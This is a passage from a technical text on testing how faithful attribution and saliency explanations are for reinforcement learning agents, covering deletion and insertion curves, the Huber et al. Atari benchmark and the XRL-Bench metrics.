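2. Sort the features by attribution, highest first.
3. Mask the next N features in the ranking, keep the earlier ones masked, and record the output for the action noted in step 1.
4. Repeat step 3 until no feature keeps its real value.
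5. Compute the area under the recorded outputs.

For an insertion curve, the tester starts with the reference input and, in step 3, restores the next N features to their real values. For both types of curve, the tester repeats the procedure for many states and averages the areas.

Write h_0, …, h_n for the recorded outputs. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines, which gives

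area = (h_0/2 + h_1 + h_2 + … + h_(n−1) + h_n/2) / n

The horizontal axis is the share of features masked or restored so far, from 0 to 1, so the area under the curve is roughly its average height. A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

This calculation uses only the order of the features. An attribution of (2, 2, 1) gets the same score as one of (200, 200, 1), although the second implies that speed hardly mattered. The curves therefore can't test whether an attribution's numbers add up to the right total, which efficiency and completeness guarantee. The first and last points are also the same for every ranking, because they are the scores of the untouched state and the fully masked one. With CartPole's four features, masked one at a time, the ranking affects only three of the five points.

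### From pixel flipping to RISE

The test began with image classifiers. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) used it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to check heat maps for a network that recognises handwritten digits. White pixels had the value −1 and black pixels 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 flipped it. The network's score for the correct digit fell sharply when they first flipped the pixels with the highest heat-map scores, and much more slowly when they started with the pixels whose heat-map scores were closest to zero.

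Flipping is more drastic than masking because it replaces evidence with its opposite. The heat maps for a "3" gave high scores to some blank pixels on the left, where ink would make the digit an "8". Flipping the highest-scoring pixels turned threes into eights.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the test to colour photographs, where a pixel has no natural opposite. They ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled them with random values, most relevant first. They chose random values because they wanted a region to count as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the output, and they repeated each run ten times to average out the randomness. Since they were interested mainly in the most relevant regions, they stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. Their score is the area over the curve,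 known as AOPC:

AOPC = Σ (h_0 − h_k) / (L + 1), summed over k from 0 to L and averaged over images

Here L is the number of squares replaced. AOPC is the starting output minus the average height of the curve, so higher is better. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) equates the deletion score with 1 − AOPC. This is about right for a confident classifier, whose output starts close to 1, but not generally for a Q-value, which can start at any value.

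Samek and colleagues also scored random rankings as a control. On one of their three photo datasets, heat maps based on plain gradients scored worse than the random rankings. The network had been trained on a different dataset, and they suspect its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the deletion and insertion metrics in *RISE*, along with the perturbation method of the same name. They gradually masked or restored the whole image and took the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. According to *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022), these metrics differ from the earlier test mainly in taking replacement pixels from a reference image instead of random noise.

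Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to zero in their deletion test, but start their insertion test from a heavily blurred copy of the image. They point out that sharp edges can mislead a classifier. For example, an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas might look like a balloon. A blurred canvas reduces this problem, and it raised the insertion scores of every method they tested. Blurring is less useful for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. On ImageNet photographs, with the ResNet50 network, RISE had an average deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME.

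Their pseudocode needs a small change to work on games. It deletes pixels until all of them are zero, and its horizontal axis is the share of steps taken. This makes little difference for photographs, but much of an Atari screen may be black from the start, so a ranking that leaves the black pixels until last will finish early. The calculation then stretches the curve over the whole axis and omits the flat tail, which would usually have lowered the area. Fixing the number of steps in advance avoids the problem.

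### The curves for the braking agent

The braking agent's score is 4(x1 + x2 − x1·x2) + x3, the state is (1, 1, 1), and masking sets a feature to 0. Suppose the tester masks the two sensors first and then speed. The score starts at 5 and stays there after the first step, because the second sensor still reports the obstacle. It falls to 1 once both sensors are gone and to 0 without speed. The area is (2.5 + 5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2.83. The other areas follow in the same way:

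| Ranking | Deletion curve | Deletion area | Insertion curve | Insertion area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1, x2, x3 | 5, 5, 1, 0 | 2.83 | 0, 4, 4, 5 | 3.50 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 5, 4, 4, 0 | 3.50 | 0, 1, 5, 5 | 2.83 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 5, 5, 4, 0 | 3.83 | 0, 4, 5, 5 | 3.83 |

Swapping the two sensors does not change the scores, so these three rows cover all six possible rankings. A random ranking would average 3.39 on both deletion and insertion. Shapley values and IG rank the sensors first and beat that average on both metrics, while the plain gradient ranks speed first and does worse on both.

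The best ranking for insertion, however, is x1, x3, x2. Once one sensor is back, the other adds nothing, so the best next step is to restore speed. This ranking is also the worst for deletion, since it leaves one sensor in place until the last step. A method that satisfies the symmetry axiom cannot produce this ranking, because it gives both sensors the same score and so cannot place speed between them. A tester who used insertion alone would therefore give the highest score to an attribution that treats two identical sensors differently.

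The deletion curves also cross. After one step, the speed-first ranking has the lower output (4 against 5), but after two steps the sensors-first ranking does (1 against 4). No ranking can be best at both steps, because speed is the best single feature to mask but the two sensors are the best pair. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), a paper on training explanations to maximise the area directly, states that if the best set of each size contains the best set of the size below, the ranking with the best area also gives the best set at every size. The braking agent meets this condition for insertion but not for deletion, and agents with redundant features can easily fail to meet it.

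### Insertion is deletion in reverse

If both tests use the same mask, the insertion area of any ranking equals the deletion area of the reversed ranking. For example, the insertion area for x1, x2, x3 equals the deletion area for x3, x2, x1.

The insertion curve has the same area as the curve for deleting features in reverse order, because the two pass through the same outputs in opposite directions. With d features, restoring the first k in the ranking leaves the other d − k masked. Deleting in reverse order masks those same d − k features first, so it produces the same input after d − k steps.

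This explains the odd result for x1, x3, x2. Its reverse is x2, x3, x1, which is the same ranking with sensors x1 and x2 swapped. Its insertion and deletion areas must therefore be equal, so a good score on one metric means a poor score on the other. The rule also explains why random rankings average 3.39 on both metrics, because reversing every possible ranking produces the same set of rankings.

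Møller and colleagues mention combining the metrics by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. With a single mask, a random ranking then averages exactly 0. The sensors-first ranking gets 0.67, the speed-first ranking −0.67, and the ranking that scored best on insertion gets 0.

Under the usual definition of the deletion curve, the insertion area does not generally equal 1 minus the deletion area for the same ranking. Møller and colleagues write that it does, but their deletion curve removes the least important features first and plots 1 minus the output. With the usual definition, dividing the braking agent's outputs by 5 gives the sensors-first ranking an insertion area of 0.70 and a deletion area of 0.57, which do not add up to 1. The two metrics therefore provide different information even under one mask.

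Deletion removes the top-ranked features from an almost complete input, so it measures whether the policy needs them. Insertion adds them to an almost empty input, so it measures whether they are enough on their own. Research on language models calls these two properties comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines comprehensiveness as the drop in the output after deleting the selected features, and sufficiency as the drop after keeping only those features. For the braking agent, one sensor alone gives a score of 4 out of 5, so it is nearly enough by itself, but the agent does not need it.

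The reversal rule does not hold when deletion and insertion use different masks, as in the tests of Petsiuk and colleagues. The difference between a method's deletion and insertion scores then partly reflects the difference between a black screen and a blurred one.

### Choices for testing a policy

A tester must choose which output to record, such as the Q-value, the advantage, the action's probability or whether the agent still chooses the same action. Deletion scores assume that masking lowers the output. This is usually reasonable for the probability of a predicted class, but masking can also raise a Q-value. Suppose a CartPole agent facing a leaning pole gives "right" a Q-value of 20, and replacing the angle with zero raises it to 55 because the network now receives the input for an upright pole. The output depends on the angle, but a ranking that puts the angle first scores poorly because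 masking it makes the curve rise. Huber and colleagues found that their Atari agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a fully masked screen than to the original.

The tester should keep recording the output for the original action, whichever type of output is used. Shanklin and colleagues state the same convention for classifiers: the predicted class stays fixed while the input changes. Suppose the braking agent's only alternative is "coast", this time with a fixed score of 3.5. If the tester instead always recorded the higher of the two scores, the sensors-first curve would be 5, 5, 3.5, 3.5, with an area of 4.25. The speed-first curve would be 5, 4, 4, 3.5, with an area of 4.08. Speed-first would now win, because the agent's switch to "coast" would hide most of the drop in the original action's score caused by masking both sensors.

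When some attributions are negative, features can be ranked by signed score or by absolute value. Suppose a policy outputs 3x1 − 2x2 + x3, the state is (1, 1, 1), the reference is all zeros and the attributions are (3, −2, 1). The signed ranking is x1, x3, x2, and its deletion curve is 2, −1, −2, 0, with an area of −0.67. The absolute ranking is x1, x2, x3, and its curve is 2, −1, 1, 0, with an area of 0.33. The signed ranking is the right one if the aim is a falling curve, since masking x2 raises the output. It also helps in the CartPole case, where a signed method would give the angle a negative score and mask it late. Absolute values are better for finding the features that move the output most in either direction.

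Xiong and colleagues computed every score in their benchmark both ways and kept the better result. They report that SARFA and blur-based saliency produce only positive scores, so the two rankings are identical for each of these methods. Methods with signed scores therefore had two attempts at each metric instead of one.

Huber and colleagues ran every test with both a black mask and uniform random noise, because earlier work had found that the choice of mask strongly affects the result. Fel and colleagues note that a fixed mask underestimates any feature that already has the mask's value, a weakness it shares with IG's reference input. Random values avoid this problem but add noise to the score.

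The size and number of steps largely determine how much computation a curve requires. Huber and colleagues restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen. A full curve on an 84-by-84 screen takes 84 steps, so 1,000 states require about 84,000 runs of the network for each method and mask. Larger steps require fewer runs but ignore the order of the features within each step. The tester also needs a rule for ordering features with tied scores. For example, Huber and colleagues randomly ordered the pixels within each LIME superpixel, since they all have the same score.

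Stopping early can change which ranking scores better. The speed-first ranking has the better deletion curve if the tester masks only one of the braking agent's features, but the sensors-first ranking does if the tester masks two or three. The tester also has to decide whether to normalise the outputs before averaging, so that a few states with very large Q-values do not dominate the result.

### AIM, AUM, PGI and PGU

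Xiong and colleagues use four fidelity metrics instead of plain deletion and insertion areas. Two of them mask features, and the other two add noise. For M test states, they are:

AIM(K) = (1/M) × Σ 1[π(s with the top K features masked) = π(s)]

AUM(K) = (1/M) × Σ 1[π(s with the bottom K features masked) = π(s)]

PGI(K) = (1/M) × Σ E|f(s) − f(s with noise on the top K features)|

PGU(K) = (1/M) × Σ E|f(s) − f(s with noise on the bottom K features)|

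π(s) is the action chosen in state s, f is the network's output for that action, and E is the average over random draws of Gaussian noise. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The top K features are the K most important according to the attribution, and the bottom K are the K least important. Masked features are set to zero.

The final score for each metric is the area under its curve over all values of K, which avoids having to choose how many features count as important. Image states have too many inputs for this, so for them Xiong and colleagues computed the area "for K mod 10", which presumably means every tenth value.

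AIM is a deletion area that records whether the agent's action stays the same. AUM masks the least important features first, so by the reversal rule it is the matching insertion area. In the braking example with "coast" at 3.5, and with the curves starting at K = 0, the sensors-first ranking has an AIM of 0.50 and an AUM of 0.83. The speed-first ranking has an AIM of 0.83 and an AUM of 0.50. Low AIM and high AUM are good, so the sensors-first ranking scores better on both metrics.

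AIM avoids one of the problems with Q-values because it records only the agent's action, which doesn't change when every action's Q-value rises or falls equally. But AIM also gives the same result whether a mask leaves the agent's preference for that action intact or almost eliminates it.

AUM ("Accuracy on Unimportant features Masked by reference padding") measures agreement between the outputs before and after masking, just as AIM does. Xiong and colleagues mistakenly define it as the degree of "disparity" between these outputs, which would make lower values better. But the name refers to accuracy, their tables mark higher values as better, and they based AUM on a text classification measure that counts how often the prediction stays the same.

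PGI and PGU (prediction gap on important and unimportant features) add small amounts of noise to the features, so unlike the other two, they measure how sensitive the output is close to the current state. In the braking example, adding noise e1 and e2 to the two sensors and e3 to speed changes the score by e3 − 4·e1·e2. With a standard deviation of 0.1, noise on speed alone changes the score by 0.080 on average. Noise on one sensor alone does not change it, and noise on both sensors changes it by only 0.025 on average.

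The speed-first ranking therefore has a PGI of 0.080 for both K = 1 and K = 2, while the sensors-first ranking has 0 and 0.025. Higher PGI is better, so the speed-first ranking scores better on this metric, although it scores worse on AIM and AUM. The small noise never removes the obstacle, which is also why the plain gradient is zero for both sensors. A method can thus score well on PGI by describing the effects of small changes, even if it misses the effect of removing a feature.

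PGI and PGU are also measured in the units of the network's output. If a designer multiplied every reward by 10 and the Q-values grew in proportion, both metrics would become 10 times larger, although the agent's behaviour and the explanations would stay the same. Xiong and colleagues report PGI values of about 4.8 to 6.2 in Lunar Lander and about 0.4 to 0.7 in CartPole. Readers can use these values to rank methods within each game, but can't conclude from them that explanations are more faithful in Lunar Lander.

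Comparing AIM and AUM across games is also risky, even though both always lie between 0 and 1. An agent that nearly always takes the same action may keep taking it under almost any mask, which raises both scores regardless of the ranking.

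## Five perturbation methods on four Atari games

The method that scores best in a fidelity test can depend on either the mask used or the output recorded. Huber and colleagues showed this by comparing five perturbation methods on agents trained to play Atari games. They describe their 2022 journal article as the first to measure and compare the fidelity of saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning agents. Most earlier evaluations involved showing the maps to people or, as Puri and colleagues did, comparing them with human choices.

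The four games were Ms. Pac-Man (Pac-Man for short), Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, each played by a separate DQN agent. DQNs play Space Invaders and Breakout very well but do badly at Pac-Man and Frostbite, so the study covers both strong and weak agents.

### An early version with a clear winner

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021), the first preprint of the study, compared occlusion, blur-based saliency, RISE and LIME. It tested them with insertion curves that started from a black screen and tracked the probability of the agent's original action.

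Occlusion originally used gray patches, but its maps for Pac-Man showed no consistent pattern. The researchers suspected that the agent treated the patches as walls, which are also gray in its input, so they switched to black. Black occlusion then had the largest area on all four games. On Pac-Man it scored 0.280, ahead of RISE at 0.207 and LIME at 0.156, while gray occlusion came last at 0.101. The researchers concluded that black occlusion suited these agents best.

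However, the test also used black as its mask. On Pac-Man, every method that masked with black scored higher than the two that used gray or blur. The same was true in the preprint's second application, a network that recognises emotions in photographs of faces. LIME and RISE, which mask with black, scored 0.714 and 0.623, while gray occlusion and blur-based saliency scored 0.570 and 0.522. The preprint suggested that LIME might be better suited to complex images such as faces, but the result could be explained just as well by LIME and the test using the same mask.

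### The journal version

The journal version is close to a new study. It adds SARFA, a second mask, separate tests for the Q-value and the advantage, a search for good settings, and a random ranking as a control. It also corrects the relevance term in SARFA's formula. The SARFA scores are the same as in the version with the faulty formula, so the error was probably only in the write-up.

Huber and colleagues used only insertion because they felt deletion was too similar to the way perturbation methods create their maps. Masking a single patch, as occlusion does, is almost the same as the first step of a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts from a fully masked screen, which occlusion, blur-based saliency and SARFA never use. This makes the test more independent of the methods, although a method that masks with black still has something in common with a test that starts from black. Unlike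 deletion, insertion also does not test whether the agent needs the top-ranked pixels.

They computed four insertion curves for each of 1,000 states per game, restoring 84 pixels at a time. They masked the pixels with either black or random noise. For each mask, one curve recorded the Q-value of the chosen action, and the other recorded how far that Q-value exceeded the mean across all actions. Recording both separates the value of the state from the choice of action.

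Averaging the curves was difficult because the Pac-Man agent's Q-values were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. One option was to rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1:

f(x) = (x − b) / (t − b)

Here x is the recorded output, t is the output for the original screen and b is the output for the fully masked one. The rescaling fails when b is greater than t, as it sometimes was for these agents. If t is 20 and b is 25, an output of 24 becomes 0.2 and one of 30 becomes −1, so the better ranking gets the lower score. If t and b are almost equal, the rescaled values become very large.

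The researchers compared this formula with two alternatives, dividing by t and not normalising the outputs. They ran all three on 28 variants of occlusion and preferred the one with the lowest standard deviation across states. For Q-values, the standard deviation was 1.14 to 2.06 after division by t, 5.16 to 10.17 without normalisation, and 10.33 to 48.56 with the full formula. For advantages, it was lowest without normalisation, at 0.84 to 1.42, and reached 165.20 with the full formula. They therefore divided the Q-values by t and did not normalise the advantages.

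The low standard deviation supports this choice less than it seems to. Dividing Q-values of up to 50 by t shrinks all the numbers, including their standard deviation, whether or not the test becomes more reliable. Dividing small advantages by t has the opposite effect. Comparing the standard deviation with the size of the differences between methods would have been more informative.

### Searching 4,918 settings

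Perturbation methods have settings such as patch size or the number of masks, and users often adjust them until the maps look reasonable. Huber and colleagues object that this selects for convincing maps, which may not match what the agent relies on. They instead scored 4,918 combinations of settings on the insertion tests, giving equal weight to the two masks and to the Q-value and the advantage.

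Running the search on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so they used ten Pac-Man states. They compared 22 candidate sets of ten and kept the one whose ranking of the 28 occlusion variants best matched the ranking on all 1,000 states. The rank correlation was 0.95 for the Q-value and 0.96 for the advantage. The best set came from an algorithm that picks important and diverse moments of play.

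They also excluded any setting that needed more than three seconds per map, which affected the results. In the search, black occlusion scored 6.76 with single-pixel patches but 2.33 with two-by-two patches. The single-pixel version took about 11 seconds, so the final comparison used the larger patches. SARFA's best setting, which scored 7.03, was also too slow, and its replacement scored 1.46.

The search did not tune the methods equally. The researchers tried ten values for blur-based saliency, whose only setting is the radius of the blurred circle, and 40 combinations of settings for occlusion. Nearly all of the remaining combinations were for RISE and LIME. The search also used the same tests as the final comparison, and its ten states came from one of the four games. The final scores therefore show how well each method can do on these tests after tuning, and it may do worse on tests it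 was not tuned for.

### The winner depends on the recorded output

The search selected black masks for both occlusion and SARFA. With these settings, Huber and colleagues obtained the following average areas on Pac-Man, shown with their standard deviations:

| Method | Q-value, black mask | Advantage, black mask | Q-value, noise mask | Advantage, noise mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 1.23 ± 1.6 | 0.54 ± 1.3 | −0.52 ± 1.2 |
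| SARFA | 0.83 ± 1.8 | 1.70 ± 0.8 | 0.76 ± 1.2 | −0.74 ± 1.3 |
| Blur-based saliency | 0.66 ± 0.8 | 0.15 ± 0.3 | 0.75 ± 0.7 | −0.03 ± 0.8 |
| RISE | 1.01 ± 1.8 | 0.21 ± 0.4 | 1.10 ± 2.0 | −0.01 ± 1.1 |
| LIME (SLIC superpixels) | 2.47 ± 4.4 | 0.67 ± 0.5 | 0.62 ± 1.1 | −0.36 ± 1.1 |
| Random ranking | 0.53 ± 0.8 | 0.06 ± 0.3 | 0.85 ± 1.5 | −0.22 ± 1.0 |

With the black mask, occlusion scored highest on the Q-value and SARFA scored highest on the advantage. SARFA's Q-value score was not far above the random ranking's. These results fit the methods' formulas, since SARFA, unlike occlusion, compares the chosen action with the others.

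In Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at marked the score display, whereas the other methods' maps often did. The score helps predict how valuable a state is, but a player does not need it to decide which way to turn.

SARFA also had the highest advantage score with the black mask on Frostbite (1.22 ± 0.9) and Space Invaders (0.59 ± 0.4). Occlusion's lead on the Q-value was less consistent. It was far ahead of the random ranking on Frostbite, at 5.65 ± 3.1 against 0.51 ± 0.4, but all three versions of LIME narrowly beat it on Space Invaders. The main exception was Breakout, where one version of LIME scored 7.48 ± 9.6 for the Q-value, compared with 3.16 ± 4.2 for occlusion, and another beat SARFA on the advantage by 0.71 to 0.53. Scores also varied most from state to state in Breakout.

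After division by t, every curve ends at 1, so an average area of 3.08 means that partly restored Pac-Man screens often had much higher Q-values than the real screen. A method can achieve this by restoring the ghosts last, because a screen without ghosts looks safe. Occlusion would do this whenever hiding a ghost raises the Q-value, since it then gives the ghost a low score. Blur-based saliency squares the changes in the output, so it can rank a ghost near the top and get a lower score for restoring it early. Someone who wants to know why Pac-Man turned around might still prefer the map that marks the ghost. Restoring ghosts late cannot fully explain the high scores, because RISE also ranks an object lower if showing it reduces the Q-value, but it scored only 1.01.

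### When a random ranking comes first

With the noise mask, all the methods did poorly on the advantage. On Frostbite, the random ranking scored 0.40 ± 1.2 and the best method, blur-based saliency, scored 0.38 ± 1.2. On Space Invaders, the random ranking scored 0.89 ± 4.2, ahead of two versions of LIME at 0.87.

The random ranking's lead of 0.02 on Frostbite and Space Invaders is too small to show that random maps are better. The standard deviations describe how much the scores vary from state to state. For 1,000 independent states, the uncertainty of an average would be about 1/32 of the standard deviation, or 0.04 for the random ranking on Frostbite and 0.13 on Space Invaders. The true uncertainty is larger because successive game states are similar. With these settings, none of the methods produced a ranking that was detectably better than chance on those two tests. By contrast, SARFA's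 lead of 1.64 over the random ranking on Pac-Man with the black mask is far too large to be noise of this kind.

The noise mask also pushes the agents' outputs outside a sensible range. On Space Invaders, every method in the main comparison, including the random ranking, had a negative average area for the Q-value, from −0.39 to −1.12. The score there never goes down, so no state can have a true value below zero. A ranking that changes such outputs may reveal little about how the agent plays.

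### Changing the methods' masks reverses the order

Huber and colleagues knew from their search that the colour of a method's mask affected its scores. They therefore reran occlusion with gray patches and SARFA with blurred circles, keeping all other settings the same. The table compares the two versions of each method on the output that suited it best:

| Method and output | Game | Test mask | Method with black mask | Method with gray or blur | Random ranking |
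| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion, Q-value | Pac-Man | black | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 0.32 ± 0.2 | 0.53 ± 0.8 |
| Occlusion, Q-value | Pac-Man | noise | 0.54 ± 1.3 | 2.98 ± 3.5 | 0.85 ± 1.5 |
| Occlusion, Q-value | Frostbite | black | 5.65 ± 3.1 | 0.50 ± 0.5 | 0.51 ± 0.4 |
| Occlusion, Q-value | Frostbite | noise | 0.56 ± 1.0 | 3.54 ± 2.3 | 0.88 ± 1.1 |
| SARFA, advantage | Pac-Man | black | 1.70 ± 0.8 | 0.23 ± 0.4 | 0.06 ± 0.3 |
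| SARFA, advantage | Pac-Man | noise | −0.74 ± 1.3 | 1.12 ± 1.0 | −0.22 ± 1.0 |
| SARFA, advantage | Frostbite | black | 1.22 ± 0.9 | 0.30 ± 0.3 | 0.16 ± 0.2 |
| SARFA, advantage | Frostbite | noise | 0.20 ± 1.2 | 0.73 ± 1.2 | 0.40 ± 1.2 |

The order reversed in every pair of rows. Black occlusion was about six times as good as the random ranking on Pac-Man with a black test mask, but worse than random with a noise mask. Gray occlusion did the opposite. Both versions used the same formula to turn Q-values into importance scores, so the difference comes entirely from the patches.

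The random ranking also no longer came first. On the advantage with a noise mask, SARFA with blur now led on Frostbite, at 0.73, and gray occlusion led on Space Invaders, at 1.04 ± 3.5, though this lead is still small compared with the variation between states.

Gray probably matches the noise mask because uniform noise between black and white averages to mid-gray. A network that combines neighbouring pixels may therefore respond to a noisy region somewhat as it does to a gray one. Blurring has a similar effect in Pac-Man, where the gray walls smear into their surroundings. This result surprised the researchers, because blurring was meant to avoid depending on an arbitrary colour.

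The reversal was weaker in the other two games. On Space Invaders, SARFA with blur scored 0.44 for the advantage with a black test mask, well above the random ranking's 0.13. On Breakout, gray occlusion did slightly worse than black occlusion on the Q-value even with the noise mask (−0.83 against −0.72). Matching the masks therefore helps a lot in some games but does not guarantee a better score.

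Black and gray occlusion maps can each be accurate about the change that produced them. A black patch in Pac-Man removes an object, so black occlusion shows which objects' presence affects the Q-value. A gray patch may add something that looks like a wall, which can affect the agent differently. Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods identifies the most relevant region in general, and they advise researchers to decide which change and which output they care about before choosing a method. RISE came closest to doing well on all four tests, but it scored well below occlusion and SARFA when their masks matched the test.

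### Randomising the agent's network

The study also included a check that Julius Adebayo and colleagues designed for image classifiers in 2018. It replaces a network's learned weights with random ones instead of masking pixels in ranked order. The idea is that a map that stays the same after this change cannot describe what the network has learned.

In this check, the tester first randomises the output layer's weights, draws a new saliency map for the same state and measures its similarity to the original. The tester then repeats this, randomising the next layer down as well each time, until the whole network is random. Huber and colleagues did this for 1,000 states per game, using three measures of similarity, which compare pixel rankings, local structure and edges respectively. They also counted inverted copies of the original map as similar.

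Low similarity is only a minimum requirement for a good method. Pairs of completely random maps had average similarities of 0.04 or less, so a method that ignored the agent and returned random numbers would pass easily. The check can only identify bad methods, so the researchers did not use it to tune the settings.

Most of the methods passed, but blur-based saliency failed because its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. That layer turns the network's internal features into Q-values, so a map that hardly depends on it can explain little about why the agent preferred one action to another.

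Blur-based saliency differs from occlusion in both its mask and its formula, so the researchers changed one at a time to see which affected how much the maps depend on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Replacing the formula with occlusion's, which uses only the chosen action, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. The original formula adds up the squared changes in the outputs for all actions, so the researchers think it measures a general disturbance of the output layer.

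A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the layer before the output has two features. Blurring region A changes them by 3 and 1, and blurring region B changes them by 0.5 and 0.5. The chosen action's Q-value weights the features by 1 and −3, and the other action's by 2 and 1. The tester then replaces these weights with −1 and 2 for the chosen action and 1 and 1 for the other:

| Score | Region A | Region B | Ranked first |
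| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All actions, learned weights | 24.5 | 1.6 | A |
| All actions, random weights | 8.5 | 0.6 | A |
| Chosen action, learned weights | 0 | 1 | B |
| Chosen action, random weights | 1 | −0.5 | A |

The formula for all actions ranks A first both times, because blurring A changes the features more than blurring B does, and almost any weights will turn that into a large total change. The formula for the chosen action ranks B first with the learned weights, because the two effects of blurring A cancel out, but its ranking changes when the weights change.

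LIME also had one poor result, a high similarity on the measure that compares edges. This is probably harmless, because LIME divides a given screen into the same superpixels whatever the network's weights are. The superpixel borders therefore appear in every map, even when the scores inside them change.

### After 2022

The doctoral thesis *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) reprints the results unchanged and draws the same conclusions, so it is not an independent replication. It lists fidelity metrics designed for reinforcement learning as future work because the four insertion tests gave such different results.

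The thesis also applies the randomisation check to a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network to the pixels. On Pac-Man, the resulting maps depended on the learned weights, but too little on those of the last layers, so they did not distinguish well between actions. Blur-based saliency had a similar weakness, although it uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

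The thesis also offers a way to separate the two kinds of value in the map. In a network with separate streams for the state's value and the actions' advantages, like that of Wang and colleagues, Huber traces each stream back to the screen and colours the results red and green. A tester could then compare each part of the map with the output it is meant to explain, instead of penalising the whole map for mixing them.

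The benchmark covered only perturbation methods, image inputs and DQN agents, whose design was already several years old. Huber and colleagues expected the difference between the Q-value and the advantage to carry over to tabular inputs, as long as the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. They did not expect their findings about masks to carry over, since blurring and superpixels cannot be applied meaningfully to a list of numbers such as CartPole's.

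## XRL-Bench on tabular inputs: seven methods in four environments

Xiong and colleagues built XRL-Bench to compare Shapley-style, gradient-based and perturbation methods. They ran most of their tests on tabular inputs. On those inputs, their own method, TabularSHAP, did best when they masked features with zeros, but LIME and the gradient-based methods usually did better when they added a little noise to the features.

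### Agents, data and methods

Xiong and colleagues at Fuxi AI Lab, part of the Chinese games company NetEase, built XRL-Bench as a shared test for methods that score an agent's inputs. Without one, nobody could tell which methods were accurate. The open-source software has three parts: environments with trained agents, explanation methods, and metrics. Researchers can load a saved agent and its recorded data, plug in a new method and evaluate it with a few lines of code.

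Four of the environments have tabular inputs:

| Environment | Features | Actions | Recorded states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dunk City Dynasty | 520 | 52 | 18,889 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 4 | 219,392 |
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 125,228 |
| Flappy Bird | 12 | 2 | 129,248 |

Dunk City Dynasty is NetEase's online basketball game, and its 520 input features describe the six players on the court and the overall state of play. In Lunar Lander, the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. In Flappy Bird, it decides when a bird should flap to pass through gaps between pipes.

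Each environment has one trained agent, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the methods would rank in the same order for a second agent trained the same way from a different random start. The Dunk City agent is an actor-critic, which learns a policy and an estimate of how good each state is. The other three are small DQNs with 64 units per hidden layer. Training continued until the agents played well, which for Lunar Lander meant an average score above 220 over the last 100 episodes.

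The seven methods are TabularSHAP, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, IG, SARFA, blur-based saliency and LIME.

Blur-based saliency is an odd choice for lists of numbers, because their order is often arbitrary. In CartPole, a blur along the list would mix the cart's position with its velocity only because the two are listed next to each other. Xiong and colleagues describe the method as a Gaussian blur but do not explain how they adapted it to tabular inputs.

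### The protocol

AIM and AUM test a ranking by masking features, while PGI and PGU test it by adding noise to them. Each score is the area under a curve across all values of K.

For each score, Xiong and colleagues ranked features by both signed and absolute attributions and kept the better result. They tried absolute values because a feature with a strongly negative attribution often counts heavily against the chosen action. The published table does not show which ranking produced each number, so a method's AIM may come from one ranking and its AUM from the other.

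The mask for AIM and AUM is zero, which means something different in each game:

- In CartPole, all zeros describe a centred cart with an upright pole.
- In Lunar Lander, positions are measured from the landing pad, and two of the eight features record whether each leg touches the ground. All zeros describe a lander that is upright and still at the pad with neither leg touching, which is close to a contradiction. During most of the flight the leg features are already zero, so masking them does nothing.
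- In Flappy Bird, a zero for a pipe's position is a real place on the screen.
- In Dunk City, some features are categories, such as a player's ID. The network looks up a list of learned numbers for each ID, so replacing an ID with zero substitutes another entry in that lookup table.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) warn that zero masking can distort fidelity scores by creating off-distribution inputs. Their paper, *AIM*, uses the same acronym for a different method.

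The example code that Xiong and colleagues published gives the evaluator the environment, which comes with the trained agent, along with the states, actions and attributions, but not the surrogate tree ensemble that TabularSHAP explains. The masked states therefore go to the agent. If they went to the surrogate, a good score would show only that TreeSHAP describes trees well. With the agent receiving them, any difference between how the surrogate and the agent use their inputs can lower TabularSHAP's scores, which makes its good scores more impressive.

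Xiong and colleagues do not name the reference inputs for DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP or IG, saying only that every method used the default settings of its original implementation. This is a serious gap because the same method can rank features differently under a different reference. An all-zero reference would also match the test's mask, whereas a sample of recorded states would not. TabularSHAP needs no reference state, and in the examples its attributions start from the average model output over the dataset.

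The omission is surprising because the lab had studied this problem. Four of the benchmark's researchers co-wrote a 2023 preprint, *Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value*, according to the *Runze Wu 0001* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography.

The results also have no error bars and no random ranking for comparison.

### Masking favours TabularSHAP, noise does not

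The first table gives AIM and then AUM for each environment. Lower AIM and higher AUM are better, and the best values are in bold.

| Method | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | CartPole | Flappy Bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabularSHAP | **0.214** / **0.894** | **0.116** / **0.693** | **0.134** / **0.960** | **0.331** / 0.566 |
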